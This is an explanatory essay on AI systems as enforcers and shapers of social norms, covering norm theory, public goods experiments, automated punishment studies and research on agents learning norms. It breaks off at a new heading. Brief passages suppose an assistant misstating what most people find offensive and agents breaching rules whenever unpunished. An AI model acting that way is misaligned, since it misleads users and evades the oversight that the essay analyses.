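# AI systems as enforcers and shapers of social norms

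## What a norm is, and how following one differs from enforcing one

In machine enforcement of social norms, an AI or other automated system detects breaches of a group's rules, chooses the sanction, or does both. Online platforms use such systems to remove posts and suspend accounts. Chatbots refuse requests that their developers regard as improper. When several AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) work together, one can report another or shut it out. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, list content moderation and resource allocation among the things AI systems now do in ordinary social life, and they treat AI's effect on how groups form norms as a subject for research.

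Enforcement concerns how an AI system responds when somebody else behaves unacceptably, which is a less familiar problem than making the system itself behave acceptably. Understanding why enforcement raises its own difficulties requires a fairly exact idea of what a norm is and what makes people follow it.

### What makes a rule a social norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives an influential account of social norms. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population when enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain type of situation, and prefer to conform to it there on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people conform, and that enough other people expect them to conform. The first belief is a descriptive expectation (Bicchieri calls it "empirical") and the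 second is a normative expectation. Together they make up a person's social expectations. These beliefs are enough for some people, but others conform only if they also believe that those who expect it of them may sanction a breach.

At a bus stop, a passenger who would rather board first stands in line because she sees others doing so and believes they would think badly of her for pushing in. If everyone crowds the door, she does too. Her preference for queuing was real, but it depended on what she believed about the other passengers.

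Norms of this kind matter where people's interests conflict but everyone could do better by cooperating. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Bicchieri's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who cares only about her own payoff defects whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A player who follows a norm of cooperation instead ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, and defecting against a cooperator third. She now does best to cooperate if the other player cooperates, though still to defect if the other defects. The norm turns the dilemma into a game with two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other.

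A norm can therefore collapse when many people break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of a community with strict standards of honesty. One dishonest newcomer would meet hostility and perhaps exclusion. But if a large band of thieves moved in, people would stop expecting honesty and lose their reason to be honest, and the norm would probably disappear.

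The same test, whether a person would still conform if others stopped, separates social norms from habits and moral rules. Brushing one's teeth is a habit because people do it whether or not others do. A moral rule requires unconditional commitment. Someone who refuses to kill does not first check how many others refuse, although Bicchieri concedes in a note that extreme surroundings can weaken even this commitment. Conventions, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate, do depend on what others do, but following them requires no sacrifice because people only want to match everyone else, whereas following a social norm often means giving something up.

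Unlike norms, laws have a codified text and formal sanctions, though in practice laws and norms support each other. In *The presence of laws and mandates is associated with increased social norm enforcement*, Mulder, Kurz and colleagues (2024) analysed four surveys with a total of 3,156 respondents and found that people were more willing to confront someone who broke a norm when a law or mandate backed the norm. For example, the longer an American state had banned texting while driving, the more willing its residents said they were to rebuke a driver for texting. That association was small, and the data do not establish that the bans caused it.

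Two features of the definition matter for machines. First, a norm can exist without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri gives the example of the Ik, hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied during a famine. They repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. They hid the work because the norm of reciprocity was so strong, yet a system that learns norms by counting what people do would miss it. Second, the definition is a reconstruction meant to yield predictions, and is not meant to describe how people reason each time they queue.

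Some philosophers give conditional preferences a less central role. Geoffrey Brennan and his co-authors, whose 2013 account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents alongside Bicchieri's, hold that a norm exists when a significant share of a group has attitudes in favour of a principle and a significant share knows this. They hold that the main function of norms is to let people hold one another to account. Praise and blame are close to central on this view, which makes the question of who, or what, gives them more pressing.

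### Sanctions and third parties

A sanction is any penalty that someone imposes on a person for breaking a norm. It may be as light as a raised eyebrow, and Bicchieri's examples range from gossip to open censure to ostracism. She also describes some people as conforming because they fear the sanction or want to please, and others because they accept that what people expect of them is reasonable. Those who accept the expectation also accept that a sanction for their own breach would be fair. A person can expect to be punished for a breach without accepting either, as when a driver learns from a speed camera that speeding costs money but doesn't change her opinion of the speed limit.

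The person who reacts to a breach is often the one it harmed. When someone it did not harm steps in, researchers call this third-party punishment, a term that *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* credits to 2004 work by Ernst Fehr and colleagues. Examples include a bystander who tells a stranger to pick up his litter and a colleague who stops inviting a known bully to lunch. In the research literature, the punisher usually gives up money, makes an effort or takes a risk to punish, whereas an automated system takes no such risk.

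People often don't confront someone who breaks a norm, and most who keep quiet do so because they fear how the other person will react. In field studies that Mulder and colleagues bring together, between 4% and 10% of people confronted someone who littered, 19% someone who blocked the walking side of an escalator, 20% someone who made a sexually harassing comment, and 50% someone who broke the silence in a quiet train. Some of these people were not strictly third parties, since a blocked escalator delays whoever stands behind.

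### The deterrence condition and what it leaves out

The simplest theory of compliance weighs a gain against a risk. Let *g* be what a person gains by breaking a rule, *s* what the sanction would cost her, and *p* the chance that it comes. She complies when

*p* × *s* > *g*.

Suppose someone gains 10 by violating a norm and the sanction is 40. At a 10% chance of being sanctioned, the expected loss is 4, so the violator comes out ahead on average. At 90%, the expected loss is 36 and the violator comes out behind. The gain and the expected loss are equal at 25%. An enforcer who can't raise the chance above 10% would need a sanction above 100 to outweigh the gain. Mulder and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work for the assumption behind laws and mandates that a strict enough punishment deters, and they regard the evidence for it as good.

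The inequality has no term for other people's conduct or opinions. It falsely implies that people stop complying when there is no chance of a sanction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to early cost-benefit models on the grounds that people go on conforming in complete anonymity, and anthropologists have described norms that carry no sanctions at all.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) measured the gap in online experiments with 14,034 participants. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line while their 20 money units shrank by one unit a second. A red traffic light stood on the way, and the instructions said the rule was to wait for green. Participants were alone and anonymous, waiting cost them about half of what they could have earned, and jumping the light hurt nobody. In the baseline for testing sanctions, 55% still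 waited. In another group, a violation cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, and 61% waited. In two more groups, a violation cancelled the donation and could also lead the software, without any human judge, to take all of the violator's earnings from the task. Participants knew the probability of this sanction beforehand. When it was 10%, 62% waited, and when it was 90%, 78% did.

A risk-neutral person who cares only about money would jump the light when the chance of a sanction is 10% and wait when it is 90%. The condition therefore predicts compliance near zero in the first group and near 100% in the second. The higher chance of a sanction raised compliance by 16 percentage points, but about four fifths of the compliance at 90% was already present at 10%, where the condition predicts almost none.

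Much of that remainder depends on social expectations. When Gächter and colleagues asked participants what they would do depending on how many others obeyed, 28% chose to wait if hardly anyone else did and 56% if most others did. Compliance also rose from 35% to 56% as the share of people who condemned jumping the light went from lowest to highest. Around a fifth of participants waited regardless of what others did, and about a third never waited. In another experiment, participants watched replays of earlier players. A single violator in a group of two or more lowered compliance by about eight percentage points, and when all six players in a group broke the rule, compliance fell from 77% to 55%. Seeing the rule broken also made participants consider breaking it less inappropriate, but did not change their opinion of obeying it.

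The rule in these experiments was arbitrary, the stakes were a few coins and everything happened in one sitting, so the exact percentages will not carry over to tax or traffic rules. But the pattern fits Bicchieri's definition well, since many people keep to a rule when nobody is watching them and give it up when they find that others have.

### Following, enforcing and shaping

An AI system can follow, enforce, or shape a norm. It follows a norm by applying it to its own behavior, as when a chatbot answers an angry customer politely. It enforces a norm by changing the consequences of other people's acts, either by catching more violations, which raises *p*, or by choosing the penalty, which sets *s*. It shapes a norm by changing people's expectations. An assistant does this when it tells thousands of users that most people find a certain remark offensive, whether or not that is true, and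 a feed does it when it shows users a lot of rudeness and little disapproval of it.

One act may follow a norm, enforce it and communicate it to others. A chatbot that declines to write a cruel joke about a classmate keeps its own conduct within a norm, causes the user a little delay and embarrassment, and conveys that such jokes are unacceptable. Distinguishing these roles is still useful because they go wrong in different ways.

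A follower's error is one bad act. If the chatbot is rude to a customer, the customer has a complaint, but the norm of politeness is unharmed. An enforcer can make a different error, a false positive, which sanctions someone who broke no norm. For example, a moderation system might remove a post that quotes a slur in order to condemn it. The author loses the post and perhaps some standing, and other users who notice the removal may conclude that the subject itself is forbidden. Because the same model judges every similar post, it is likely to repeat the mistake.

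False positives also weaken deterrence. If innocent people face a chance *q* of a sanction, compliance no longer guarantees safety, and the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*) × *s* > *g*. With the earlier gain of 10 and sanction of 40, a 50% chance of catching violators is more than enough when the innocent are never sanctioned, since the expected sanction is 20. If the innocent face a 30% chance, violating raises the expected sanction by only 8, which is less than the gain, so deterrence fails.

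Experiments with human punishers suggest that people respond to this danger before it affects them. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, cooperation fell when third parties were paid to punish, even among players who had not yet been punished. Only a rule limiting punishment to unfair offers prevented the drop. Payment may also have made players distrust the punishers' motives, so the result does not apply directly to a machine that earns nothing by punishing.

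*The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020) directly supports the claim that sanctions teach onlookers. In its first experiment, 122 students read about a player who had given another only 20 points out of 100 and was told "You are selfish". Half of the students believed the message came from the player who got the 20 points, and half believed it came from an uninvolved third party. The students then estimated what others would give in the same position. The third-party group estimated that others would give 29 points on average, compared with 26 in the other group, and thought others would approve of a higher amount. They also gave more themselves, 37 points compared with 31. A second experiment with 120 students, in which the punishers took money away instead of sending a message, showed the same pattern.

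Onlookers, then, use a sanction to judge what is common and acceptable, and they conclude more from one that looks disinterested. Chen and colleagues did not include a comparison group that saw no punishment, and everyone punished in their study had in fact been stingy. They therefore did not test whether a mistaken sanction teaches a mistaken rule, but it is reasonable to infer this from their result, since an onlooker who was not there has little besides the sanction to judge by.

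### Forms of machine enforcement

Machine enforcement takes many forms, and they differ in whether they stop an act or attach a cost to it.

| Form | What the system does | Prevention or sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking in advance | Stops an upload, message or payment before it takes effect | Prevention |
| Removal | Takes down a post that people have already seen | Sanction; also limits further spread |
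| Reduced visibility | Shows a post to fewer people, often without telling its author | Limits spread; a sanction if the author notices |
| Suspension | Closes an account for a time or for good | Sanction; also prevents a repeat |
| Automatic fine | Charges a violator without a human decision in each case | Sanction |
| Refusal | Declines to carry out a request | Mostly prevention |
| Reproach | Tells someone that the conduct was wrong | Sanction |
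| Reporting | Passes a case to a person, an authority or another system | Neither alone; can lead to either |
| Exclusion of an agent | Cuts an AI agent off from shared tasks, messages or resources | Sanction; also prevents a repeat |

Prevention removes the forbidden option, while a sanction leaves it open but changes the consequences of choosing it. A car that cannot exceed the limit needs no speed camera, and its driver never has to weigh the benefit of speeding against the penalty. Prevention has an advantage where a single violation would do great harm, but it makes it harder to tell whether people follow a norm. Bicchieri observes that when nobody does a forbidden thing, one cannot tell from conduct alone whether a norm is the reason, so one has to find out what people believe. For example, if a filter blocks every insult on a forum, the posts don't show whether members would be civil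 without it.

Reduced visibility is an awkward kind of sanction, because a sanction must be recognisable as one to work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of cost-benefit models. An author who does not know that a platform is hiding her posts can learn nothing from it, and other users see no sanction either.

The last entry in the table raises the question of whether AI agents can have norms. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, apply Bicchieri's definition to groups of agents, which can sanction one another by direct punishment, loss of reputation or exclusion. They distinguish norms that a designer imposes from norms that emerge as agents imitate and correct each other. It is doubtful that a program literally expects anything, but the definition may not require it to. Bicchieri treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions,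 which show in what someone would do if circumstances changed, and researchers can test software in the same way. If an agent drops a rule when all the others do, it has at least the conditional conformity on which social norms depend. If it keeps following the rule, it is carrying out an instruction or has the counterpart of a moral rule.

People hold three competing views of the role AI should play in social norms. One is that machines should enforce norms where people fail to. Another is that AI should participate in a community's norms, and the third is that machine enforcement damages the norms it serves. These views differ on five questions: whether people treat a machine's rule or punishment like a person's, what happens when a system sanctions almost every violation, whether AI agents can police one another, whether AI can change what people regard as normal or wrong, and who decides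 what counts as a violation.

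## The case for letting machines enforce norms

The case for letting machines enforce norms starts with an old problem. Everyone in a group gains when somebody makes a cheat behave, but only the person who does it has to spend the money or effort, or risk a quarrel. Each member would therefore rather leave the job to someone else. An automated system doesn't tire or feel the fear that keeps many bystanders quiet, and it can apply the same rule to a stranger and a friend. If it is also cheap, the group gets the benefit of enforcement without any member having to volunteer.

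### Who pays for punishment

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gets 1.6 but the contributor gets only 0.4. Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player free rides while the other three contribute everything, she ends with 44, her own 20 plus 24 from the pot, and they end with 24 each.

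The free rider gains 12 tokens by not contributing, so a fine above 12 would deter her. Suppose players can fine one another after each round, paying 1 token for every 3 they take away. Many experiments use this ratio, and *Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012) cites findings that weaker punishment does not raise both contributions and welfare. Deterring the free rider then costs the punisher more than 4 tokens. If she contributes in the next round as a result, each of the other three players gets 8 more tokens. The punisher's net gain is less than 4, while the other two keep all 8. All three want the fine, but each wants someone else to pay for it. In the last round, or among strangers who will not meet again, the punisher gets nothing back.

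Purely selfish players would never punish in a last round, yet people in laboratories often punish when they gain nothing by it. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, reports that contributions fall over time when players cannot punish and rise when they can. But people also punish erratically, and in some societies they fine those who cooperated, which weakens deterrence. Andreoni and Gee cite experiments in which groups earned far less once players could take revenge on their punishers, and one in which groups earned more when nobody knew who had punished them. In another, players paid to punish even though their targets would not find out until the game was over, when it was too late to improve anyone's conduct.

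People may ignore a litterer in the street, yet punish the wrong person or punish for satisfaction in a laboratory. The case for machine enforcement therefore does not depend on people always punishing too little.

### What changes when a machine bears the cost

If a program in the four-player game takes 13 tokens from anyone who contributes nothing, the lone free rider ends with 31 instead of 44, one less than she would get by contributing. No player has to spend 4 tokens to punish her, or decide whether to. The threat is also believable, because the program will carry it out in every round, including the last. If everyone understands this and wants to earn as much as possible, everyone contributes and nobody pays a fine.

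Somebody still has to build and run the program. If each player pays 3 tokens a round for it, the group spends 12. A lone free rider lowers the group's total from 128 to 116, also a loss of 12, so a group with only one free rider gains nothing by installing the program. A group in which nobody would otherwise contribute gains 36 tokens a round after the fee. The economic case is therefore strongest where cooperation would otherwise collapse, or where one system serves so many people that each pays very little.

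Andreoni and Gee tested a mechanism of this kind, the "gun for hire" of their title. Each player in a group of four had five tokens. A token was worth $3 to a player who kept it, or $2 to every member of the group if she contributed it. The mechanism fined only the lowest contributor, by just enough to leave that player $3 worse off than the next lowest. Someone who gave three tokens while the others gave five had saved $6, and so paid a fine of $9. Each player therefore had a reason to give slightly more than the least generous of the others, and if all of them reasoned this way, they would end up giving everything.

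Players chose to pay for the mechanism over 70% of the time, and it raised welfare (earnings after the costs of punishment) by 15% to 40%. Most of the gain came because players stopped punishing one another. The mechanism requires information on only the two lowest contributions, much as police can slow motorway traffic by stopping the fastest car. Delegated enforcement can therefore work without punishing every violation.

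This mechanism always had exact information about who had given what. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) found that punishment with a random element failed to sustain cooperation among 320 people from 41 countries, who played online in groups of four. *The cost of noise* argues that punishment loses its meaning as an institution when it becomes too unreliable. A machine that applies its rule consistently removes one source of randomness, but it adds another if it misreads what people did.

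### The Algorithmic Leviathan experiment

In *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* (2023), Markussen, Putterman and Wang studied whether groups would hand punishment to a computer that makes mistakes. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which people submit to a common authority to escape conflict. Their earlier working paper, *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (2017), describes the experiment in detail. In that account, 475 participants at a university in Hangzhou played in groups of five, again with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 to every player. In the main version, which had 47 groups, players contributed either all their tokens or none, so free riding again gained a player 12 tokens.

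Each group played four rounds without sanctions, four with peer punishment and four with the computer. Under peer punishment, a player could spend 1 token to take 4 from another. The computer took 16 tokens from each apparent free rider, and every player paid 3 tokens a round to maintain it. The groups then held four majority votes, each on which arrangement to use for the next four rounds.

The researchers also varied the accuracy of the reports of who had contributed. In some conditions the reports were always correct. In others, each report had a 10% chance of being wrong, which could make a contributor look like a free rider or vice versa. Participants knew about this risk.

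| Reports to players | Reports to the computer | Groups choosing the computer | Average earnings under peer punishment | Average earnings under the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | About 50% | 36.7 | 34.7 |
| 10% wrong | Accurate | Over 90% | 28.9 | 35.8 |
| Accurate | 10% wrong | About 30% | 35.5 | 33.7 |
| 10% wrong | 10% wrong | About 70% | 29.3 | 30.7 |

Earnings are in tokens per player per round after voting began. They don't allow a clean comparison between arrangements because each group had chosen its own.

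Groups mostly chose the enforcer with the better information. But when the players and the computer were equally prone to error, about 70% chose the computer, compared with about half when both were accurate. This comparison involved only 23 groups, and the difference was statistically significant in one of the four votes. In a parallel version that let players contribute any amount, it was significant in two. The preference for the computer is plausible but not firmly established.

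The way players punished suggests a reason for this. With accurate reports, they spent an average of 3.0 tokens punishing each free rider and 0.2 punishing each contributor. With unreliable reports, the averages were 2.1 and 0.4. The errors alone would have lowered the average for free riders only to about 2.7, so players also seem to have held back. Each token spent took 4 from its target, so the extra loss from free riding fell from 11.2 tokens to 6.8, well below the 12 tokens a free rider gained. The computer, which did not hold back, fined 90% of free riders and 10% of contributors. Free riding therefore raised the expected fine by 12.8 tokens, still slightly more than the gain.

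Markussen and colleagues call the players' reluctance "scruples" and suggest that a wrongful punishment feels worse when it comes from a fellow player who could have chosen not to impose it. Earnings alone did not explain the votes. With past earnings controlled for, unreliable reports to players still made groups more likely to vote for the computer.

The experiment is good evidence that people who have tried both arrangements will often let a program punish them, even when they know that one report in ten is false. It is much weaker evidence that they are better off for it, because the computer did not demonstrably improve earnings once it made mistakes. Where both arrangements made errors, groups under the computer earned 30.7 tokens a round, compared with 33.3 in that condition's opening rounds without sanctions. Across all groups with an error-prone computer, the drop was not statistically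 significant. The opening rounds also overstate what groups would earn if they continued without sanctions, since contributions were falling quickly and most players were free riding by the fourth round.

This willingness had limits. When players had accurate reports and the computer did not, most groups rejected the computer in the first vote, even though they had earned more with it in the trial rounds (30.1 tokens compared with 27.5). They may have expected to get better at punishing one another, or disliked a system that would regularly fine innocent people.

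Voters could not choose to have no punishment, so a vote for the computer does not show that they preferred enforcement to none. They also could not choose a human authority, so some may have wanted any impersonal authority rather than a machine in particular. Telling these motives apart requires experiments that give the same power to a person and to a machine.

The program was also much simpler than a modern AI system. It imposed a fixed fine based on a yes-or-no fact, and its errors affected players at random. A moderation model has to classify posts by their meaning, and its mistakes tend to recur on similar posts.

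### When punishment raises cooperation but lowers payoffs

Even well-aimed punishment can leave a group poorer. In the four-player game, taking 12 tokens from a free rider at a cost of 4 destroys 16 tokens, whereas her free riding had cost the group only 12. The group gains overall only if the punishment leads to at least two later rounds of full contribution that would not otherwise have happened.

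Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, measured how often this trade leaves a group better off. They ran public goods games under 360 conditions with 7,100 participants, varying 14 features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. They tested each setting with and without punishment. To compare settings, they scored a group's earnings on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes and nobody pays for punishment. On this scale, the four-player group with a lone free rider scores 0.75, falling to about 0.42 in the round when somebody fines her.

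Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of players' tokens in the first wave of games and from 74% to 82% in the second. It lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, although the second drop fell just short of statistical significance. The effect on the score varied widely across settings. In the second wave, which repeated each condition 8 to 12 times, punishment lowered the score by 44% in the worst setting (from 0.72 to 0.40) and raised it by 29% in the best (from 0.63 to 0.81). The largest gain in the first wave was 43%, but that figure is less certain because the researchers ran each condition only once and had to pool similar ones.

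To find out which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a group's earnings under punishment, then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling whether players could communicate increased the error by 60%, more than three times the increase from scrambling any other feature. Punishment was more effective when players could communicate, and also when they could reward one another. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could communicate, and did so less when players saw one another's earnings.

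Where the tokens started also mattered. In some games they began in the common pot and players had to withdraw them. This improved the results of punishment when players could withdraw any amount, but worsened the results when players had to withdraw all or nothing.

A defender of machine enforcement can fairly reply that all the punishers in these games were people. A machine would spare people the expense of punishing, and it would not take revenge. However, the price of punishing and the damage it did were almost useless for predicting whether punishment helped. This counts against the hope that cheaper or harsher enforcement is enough, but doesn't rule it out. Punishers always paid at least one coin, and Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in their model could explain the result.

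The first lesson for designers is to judge a system by what the group has left after fines, running costs and mistaken penalties. Fewer violations do not show that a group is better off, since contributions rose even where punishment made groups poorer. Returning fines to the group would avoid some of the loss, although none of these experiments tested that.

Members should also be able to discuss the rule and how the system applies it. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking helps people agree on what they expect of one another and on whom to punish. A program with a fixed rule settles whom to punish, but it doesn't get people to agree on the rule. Yasseri and colleagues likewise distinguish between how a machine responds to someone's conduct and whether that person sees the response as expressing a social obligation.

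Finally, a designer should try the system in some groups and compare them with similar groups that don't use it, because the effects of punishment in a new setting can be hard to predict. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast these effects, and none did better than the statistical model. The academics' combined forecast was barely more accurate than assuming the same average result everywhere.

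## The case for AI as a participant in a community's norms

The programs in those experiments enforced a rule that the researchers had already set. Most communities have no complete list of rules. Members learn what counts as wrong partly by seeing what others disapprove of, and they maintain a rule by disapproving when someone breaks it. On the second view of AI's role, AI systems should take part in this process by learning a community's rules from its sanctions, following those rules, and helping to enforce them as other members do.

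Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, first set out the theory behind this view in 2012.

### How people come to punish the same acts

Hadfield and Weingast's model is meant to explain why people punish, whereas most theories of norms focus on why people comply. People who expect punishment have a reason to comply. The model assumes self-interested members with no inborn taste for fairness, and it has three steps.

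1. A classification institution tells the group which acts are punishable. It may be a court or a council of elders, or it may be nothing more than custom, which people learn by seeing what others do and criticise.
2. Ordinary members impose a cost on anyone who commits such an act, because they expect others to do the same. They may mock the offender, refuse to trade with him or shut him out.
3. Members avoid the acts that predictably bring punishment.

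Even a state with police and prisons depends on people to enforce its laws. If officers won't arrest people and officials ignore court orders, the written law has no effect.

People must share the labels because one person's punishment rarely deters anybody. Suppose a market trader gains 30 by selling short weight and loses 5 for every customer who leaves. He has ten customers, all willing to punish bad conduct, but four would leave over short weight, three over late delivery and three over rudeness. Short weight then costs him only 20, less than he gains, so he goes on cheating. If all ten agree that short weight is the offence, it costs him 50 and he stops, even though the customers are no more willing to punish than before.

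Leaving may also mean a longer walk to another stall, so, as in the public goods game, each customer would rather somebody else did it. Researchers disagree about why people punish anyway. They may simply enjoy punishing wrongdoers, or they may be punished themselves if they don't join in. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that punishing shows others that the order still has support. If a customer's failure to join a boycott would lead the rest to give up on boycotts, she has a selfish reason to take the longer walk. This explanation is more convincing for a village than for a city, where nobody would notice that one customer had stayed.

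Hadfield and Weingast derive from this problem several features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law. Stable labels let people know today what others will punish tomorrow. General rules cover cases that nobody has ruled on yet, and clear rules let different people reach the same answer. Neutrality matters because the institution relies on volunteers, who have little reason to take on the burden of enforcing rules that always favour somebody else. On this account, a group needs these features for its punishment to work, whether or not they are good in themselves.

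A recognised institution also lets a group change its rules without losing order. When a legislature required drivers to wear seat belts, for example, people adjusted. Custom is harder to change on purpose. Hadfield and her co-authors found that elders among the Turkana, pastoralists in Kenya, could settle new kinds of case but had little or no power to change long-standing norms.

### From communities of people to AI agents

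In March 2026, Hadfield and the computer scientists Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied the model to AI. Because the model assumes only that members pursue goals, it should in principle cover software agents. They argue that values encoded in advance will almost surely fail to keep these agents within a community's norms, even if the developer collected the values democratically.

One of their examples is an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer on price, quality and reliability. The agent faces situations that the retailer's instructions don't cover. A local official urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A salesperson for another firm sends emails that disparage a racial group. A supplier who has been delivering late offers to lower their price, to file a false complaint with a regulator about the retailer's competitor, or to pay into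 the agent's own cryptocurrency wallet.

Longer instructions would help only up to a point. Economists have long recognised that no contract can foresee every circumstance. People fill the gaps with laws and norms, but these are also incomplete, change over time and differ from place to place. For example, one community may consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to business, while another may consider them a good reason to buy elsewhere.

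Hadfield and her co-authors conclude that an agent needs normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust its conduct. They formally define greater competence as a smaller average shortfall, across many communities, relative to an agent that already knows the local rules. If the informed agent would earn 100 on average and the newcomer earns 95, the shortfall is 5. The shortfall cannot reach zero if the only way to discover some rule is to break it. They also propose new classification institutions that agents could consult in unclear cases.

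A competent agent could still cheat whenever it expected to get away with it. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore add normative compliance, which means keeping to the community's rules even when a breach would probably go unpunished. They measure it by counting how many more punishable acts an agent commits, noticed or not, than would occur if everyone followed the established pattern. They model this on Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an imagined fair-minded observer. A person who consults the spectator asks whether her conduct deserves blame, even if nobody will blame her for it.

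They also want agents to join in enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with a firm that flouts court orders. Suppose six of the trader's ten customers hand their shopping to agents that compare only prices. Short weight now costs him at most four customers, or 20, and cheating pays again. Neutral agents can thus remove punishment that people already supply, whereas the first case for machine enforcement relied on machines adding punishment that was missing. This is a prediction from the model, and how much it matters depends on how often people punish through the transactions they would delegate.

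### Learning to enforce before learning to comply

An early experiment tested whether artificial agents could learn both to punish and to comply. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues placed simple agents in a two-dimensional world full of berries. The agents learned by reinforcement, acting at random at first and gradually repeating whatever earned points. They had no built-in representation of norms or punishment. Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played at a time.

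Each berry was worth four points, but one colour was poisonous. Starting 100 time steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every berry it ate gave it only one point. The loss was hard to trace to the poisonous berry because the agent had eaten many others by then.

Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" at one another, which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the target. In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it changed colour in every other agent's view but not in its own. An agent that hit a marked agent with the beam received 35 points, a net gain of 15. The arrangement resembles medieval Iceland, which Köster and colleagues give as an example. In Iceland, a law speaker could publicly label acts as unlawful and citizen juries declared offenders outlaws, but ordinary citizens carried out the punishment.

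The researchers compared three conditions. Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo, but they did when the poisonous berry was taboo, and the group ended up with more points even after subtracting those lost to punishment. In the third condition, a harmless berry was taboo as well. Each punishment under this extra rule took a net 20 points from the group and prevented no poisoning, yet these groups earned the most for part of the training. Their advantage was statistically clear in the fourth and fifth of ten equal training periods but did not last to the end.

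The order in which the agents learned explains this result. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, a mistake that had hurt both sides. Then they got better at finding and hitting marked agents, and only later began to avoid taboo berries. Punishing takes the same skill whichever rule was broken, but complying requires an agent to recognise each forbidden berry. A second taboo led to more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Punishment then became swifter and more certain, so agents learned more easily which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

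Köster and colleagues checked this by taking agents out of the game and placing each in an otherwise empty room with a single object. Agents trained with the extra taboo were quicker to punish a marked agent and more likely to avoid the poison. Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training also spent less time poisoned in the second fifth, a relationship that was strong with one taboo but not statistically significant with two.

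The result supports Hadfield and Weingast's idea that compliance depends on effective punishment. It does not address their hardest question, because the researchers supplied both the labels and the reward for punishing. The agents did not have to agree on what was wrong or find a reason to take on the burden of enforcing it. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also does not establish that human societies have arbitrary rules for this reason.

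It also reveals little about today's agents, most of which run on language models. The berry agents learned everything by trial and error over about a billion time steps. A language model has already learned much about human norms from text before deployment, and it usually has to adapt to a new group from a few exchanges. It has difficulty distinguishing what the group requires from what people in it simply do.

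### Language models as newcomers

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reading the Room*. Hadfield co-authored both this paper and the berry study. A newcomer, run by a small Google model, had to answer difficult exam questions with the help of two established agents run by a small OpenAI model. The established agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 norms were deliberately arbitrary so that no model could have learned them in training. One required more than 400 words, and another required the made-up word "brimble" in place of "because".

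The newcomer rarely followed the norm when it had only a record of its last ten debates, even if a much stronger model wrote its messages. Its accuracy stayed below 30%. It did considerably better when the researchers added a separate component that analyzed the other agents' messages and rewrote the newcomer's draft to match. They tried four designs for this component, including one that compared accepted messages with rejected ones, but none was reliable. Their success varied with the kind of norm and the model that ran the component.

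The more revealing test gave established agents personal habits that were not part of the norm. For example, the norm might be to include a smiling face, while one established agent also wrote in lower case and another often used exclamation marks. Newcomers faced no sanctions for leaving these habits out, but they copied them anyway, in many cases more often than they followed the norm. The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the habits most. Agents designed to attend to sanctions copied them somewhat less.

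Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are expected, but they copy less when doing so has a downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the established agents habits that used many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers did not become more selective. With the component that had performed best, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. The scores fell most for the designs that had copied most, which suggests that copying was a large part of the cause, although a tight word limit could lower both scores by itself.

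The established agents and the newcomer were all small models, and only one newcomer joined one settled community, so stronger agents may do better. The error still matters for enforcement. An agent that cannot tell a habit from a rule may do no harm by copying both, but if it also punishes, it will sanction people for unusual behavior that breaks no rule.

### When machines sanction people

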